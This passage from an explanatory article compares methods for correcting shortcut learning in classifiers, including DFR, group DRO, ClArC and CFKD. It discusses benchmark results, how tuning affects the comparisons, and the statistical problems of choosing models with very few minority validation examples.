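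Tuning also changed how ERM compared with the other methods. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% with ERM, while Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% and Liu and colleagues got 47.2%. Liu and colleagues found JTT 34 points better than ERM on this data set. Idrissi and colleagues found it 4 points worse, although their JTT results varied widely between runs. The likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for settings, so a large gain over ERM in a single paper may be partly due to poor tuning of ERM.

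### Separate tests for four kinds of shift

*Change is Hard* tested 20 methods on 12 data sets of photographs, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. Its main results are for the case where nobody has recorded the spurious feature, even in the validation data, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group.

The researchers sorted the data sets by their main fault, then balanced the data while the network learned either its embedding or its last layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

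| Main fault | Balanced embedding | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Feature values missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows support Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ordinary training often produces a usable embedding and that the fault lies mainly in the last layer. Attribute imbalance is different because if very few photographs of either species show snow, the network may never learn what the animals look like on snow, and a new last layer cannot supply that information. Balancing is impossible when a feature value is missing from the data altogether.

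Pretraining on more data helped more consistently. Worst-group accuracy rose when the researchers replaced the usual ImageNet dataset with a larger one, and rose again with an even larger one.

### A test with eight images per minority group

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five correction methods on image sets with far smaller minority groups. These are the sets described earlier, where a rule based only on the spurious feature would be right for 98% or 74% of images. Each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images, except in the set of ovarian follicles.

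They trained one network on each set with ERM and then applied every method to that network. DFR, group DRO and the two ClArC variants received the true group labels, which CFKD does not need. The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, 98% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
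| Squares, 74% | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, 98% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, 74% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, 98% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, 74% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue, 98% | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
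| Cancer in tissue, 74% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicle maturity | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. It had the highest worst-group accuracy in four settings, compared with three for RR-ClArC and one each for group DRO and DFR.

On the tissue images, the correction methods could produce large gains but could also be unreliable. In the 98% version, RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%, and CFKD raised it to 45.9%. In the 74% version, however, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the images CFKD had generated but could not find out why accuracy fell.

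### Conditions that favoured CFKD

The study was not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced the method and Delzer co-wrote a later paper about it.

CFKD also relied on labels that would be hard to get in practice. A network trained on data with equal groups, rather than a person, labeled the class each altered image showed. It labeled four altered images for every training and validation image, or 4,000 on most of the sets. A pathologist would need a long time to do this and might find some of the generated images impossible to judge. Someone who already had enough unbiased data to train such a network could use it as the classifier.

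DFR was tested under unusually poor conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender set none aside because they wanted every method to have the same data. On most sets, DFR therefore had only 32 images for retraining, all from the original training data. The network usually classified these perfectly already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On the follicle set, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. There, DFR had the second-highest average group accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy.

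Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned the shortcut and fitted most of its training images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training.

CFKD's lead is still plausible, because it was the only one of the five methods to add new examples to the minority groups. But the study does not show that CFKD would beat DFR with a few dozen held-out images per group, or beat group DRO used from the start. The study also used only one uncorrected network per data set, so it cannot show how much the ranking depends on chance.

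### Choosing settings with too few minority examples

All these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps. Researchers usually choose these by comparing models on validation data. But if the validation data come from the same biased source as the training data, they contain very few of the examples that would reveal a shortcut.

Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD by average group accuracy on 200 validation images. In the 98% versions, the four groups had 98, 98, 2 and 2 images. One more correct answer raises the average by 12.5 points (1/2 × 1/4) in a two-image group but by only about 0.26 points in a 98-image group, so the choice of model depends largely on four images.

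A model that is right on half of all minority cases has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority images correctly. If someone tries 20 settings that all produce such a model, and the models' errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets a perfect minority score. A single model that is right on 90% of minority cases would get a perfect score only 66% of the time.

The next table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more examples. The last column gives the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval when the model classifies every example correctly.

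| Minority examples | Standard error if true accuracy is 80% | Lower limit if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points | 16% |
| 8 | 14 points | 63% |
| 50 | 6 points | 93% |
| 100 | 4 points | 96% |

An investigator needs about 100 examples from a group to distinguish a model with 80% accuracy on that group from one with 90%, or fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same examples. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random validation set would need 10,000 examples to include 100 from it.

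The results show signs of this problem. On the follicles, the P-ClArC model that did best in validation scored 76.6% in testing, but changing one setting would have given 81.1%. Some methods did better with the less accurate group labels from SpRAy. Group DRO, for example, rose from 56.3% to 59.6% on the 98% version of the smiling set. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mostly to the tiny validation groups. They suggest that methods with fewer settings have an advantage, because trying fewer models makes a lucky score less likely. They chose CFKD models by the share of altered images that the judge agreed had changed class, which requires no group labels.

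*Change is Hard* proposes a simpler criterion, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. On six data sets, models chosen this way had worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points lower than models chosen by their true worst-group accuracy. For models chosen by overall accuracy, the gap was 15.0 points.

Worst-class accuracy can't be a general solution, though. In the original table of wolves and huskies, the snow rule is 90% accurate on each species and the shape rule 88%, so this criterion selects the snow rule. According to the paper, only one of the six data sets, MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs, has a spurious correlation without class imbalance. On that data set, overall accuracy was almost as good a criterion, with a loss of 1.9 points compared with 1.5 for worst-class accuracy. The evidence for worst-class accuracy therefore comes mainly from data in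 which one class is rare.

### From constructed data to natural data

Many comparisons rely on Waterbirds, whose images are artificial. *Change is Hard* tests whether gains on Waterbirds carry over to ordinary photographs, text and medical data. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the methods have no group labels.

| Data set | Smallest group | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
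| CelebA hair colour | 0.9% | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.3% | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 0.2% | 50.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 2.6% | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 4.2% | 80.4% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.7% | 63.2% | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 66.4% | 64.1% | 63.8% |

DFR gained about 20 points on Waterbirds and at least 10 each on CelebA and two of the four medical sets. On the other four sets in the table, it changed the result by less than 3 points in either direction. A large gain on Waterbirds is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another data set.

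Removing a shortcut may not account for all of the large gains. Without group labels, the methods could balance only the classes, and all four data sets with large gains have unequal classes. As the resampling evidence showed, balancing classes often does little more than move the decision threshold. *Change is Hard* also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst. Some of the improvement on chest X-rays could therefore mean more false alarms in a hospital.

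The follicle dataset is the only one in Delzer and Bender's study with a natural correlation that the researchers did not strengthen. Growing follicles tend to be larger than immature ones, but the correct way to tell them apart is by the number of cell layers. All five methods raised average group accuracy, by 4 to 11 points. DFR ranked second here, although it ranked last on average across the other eight settings. The test set has only about 150 images, so CFKD's lead of 1.2 points over DFR could easily be due to chance.
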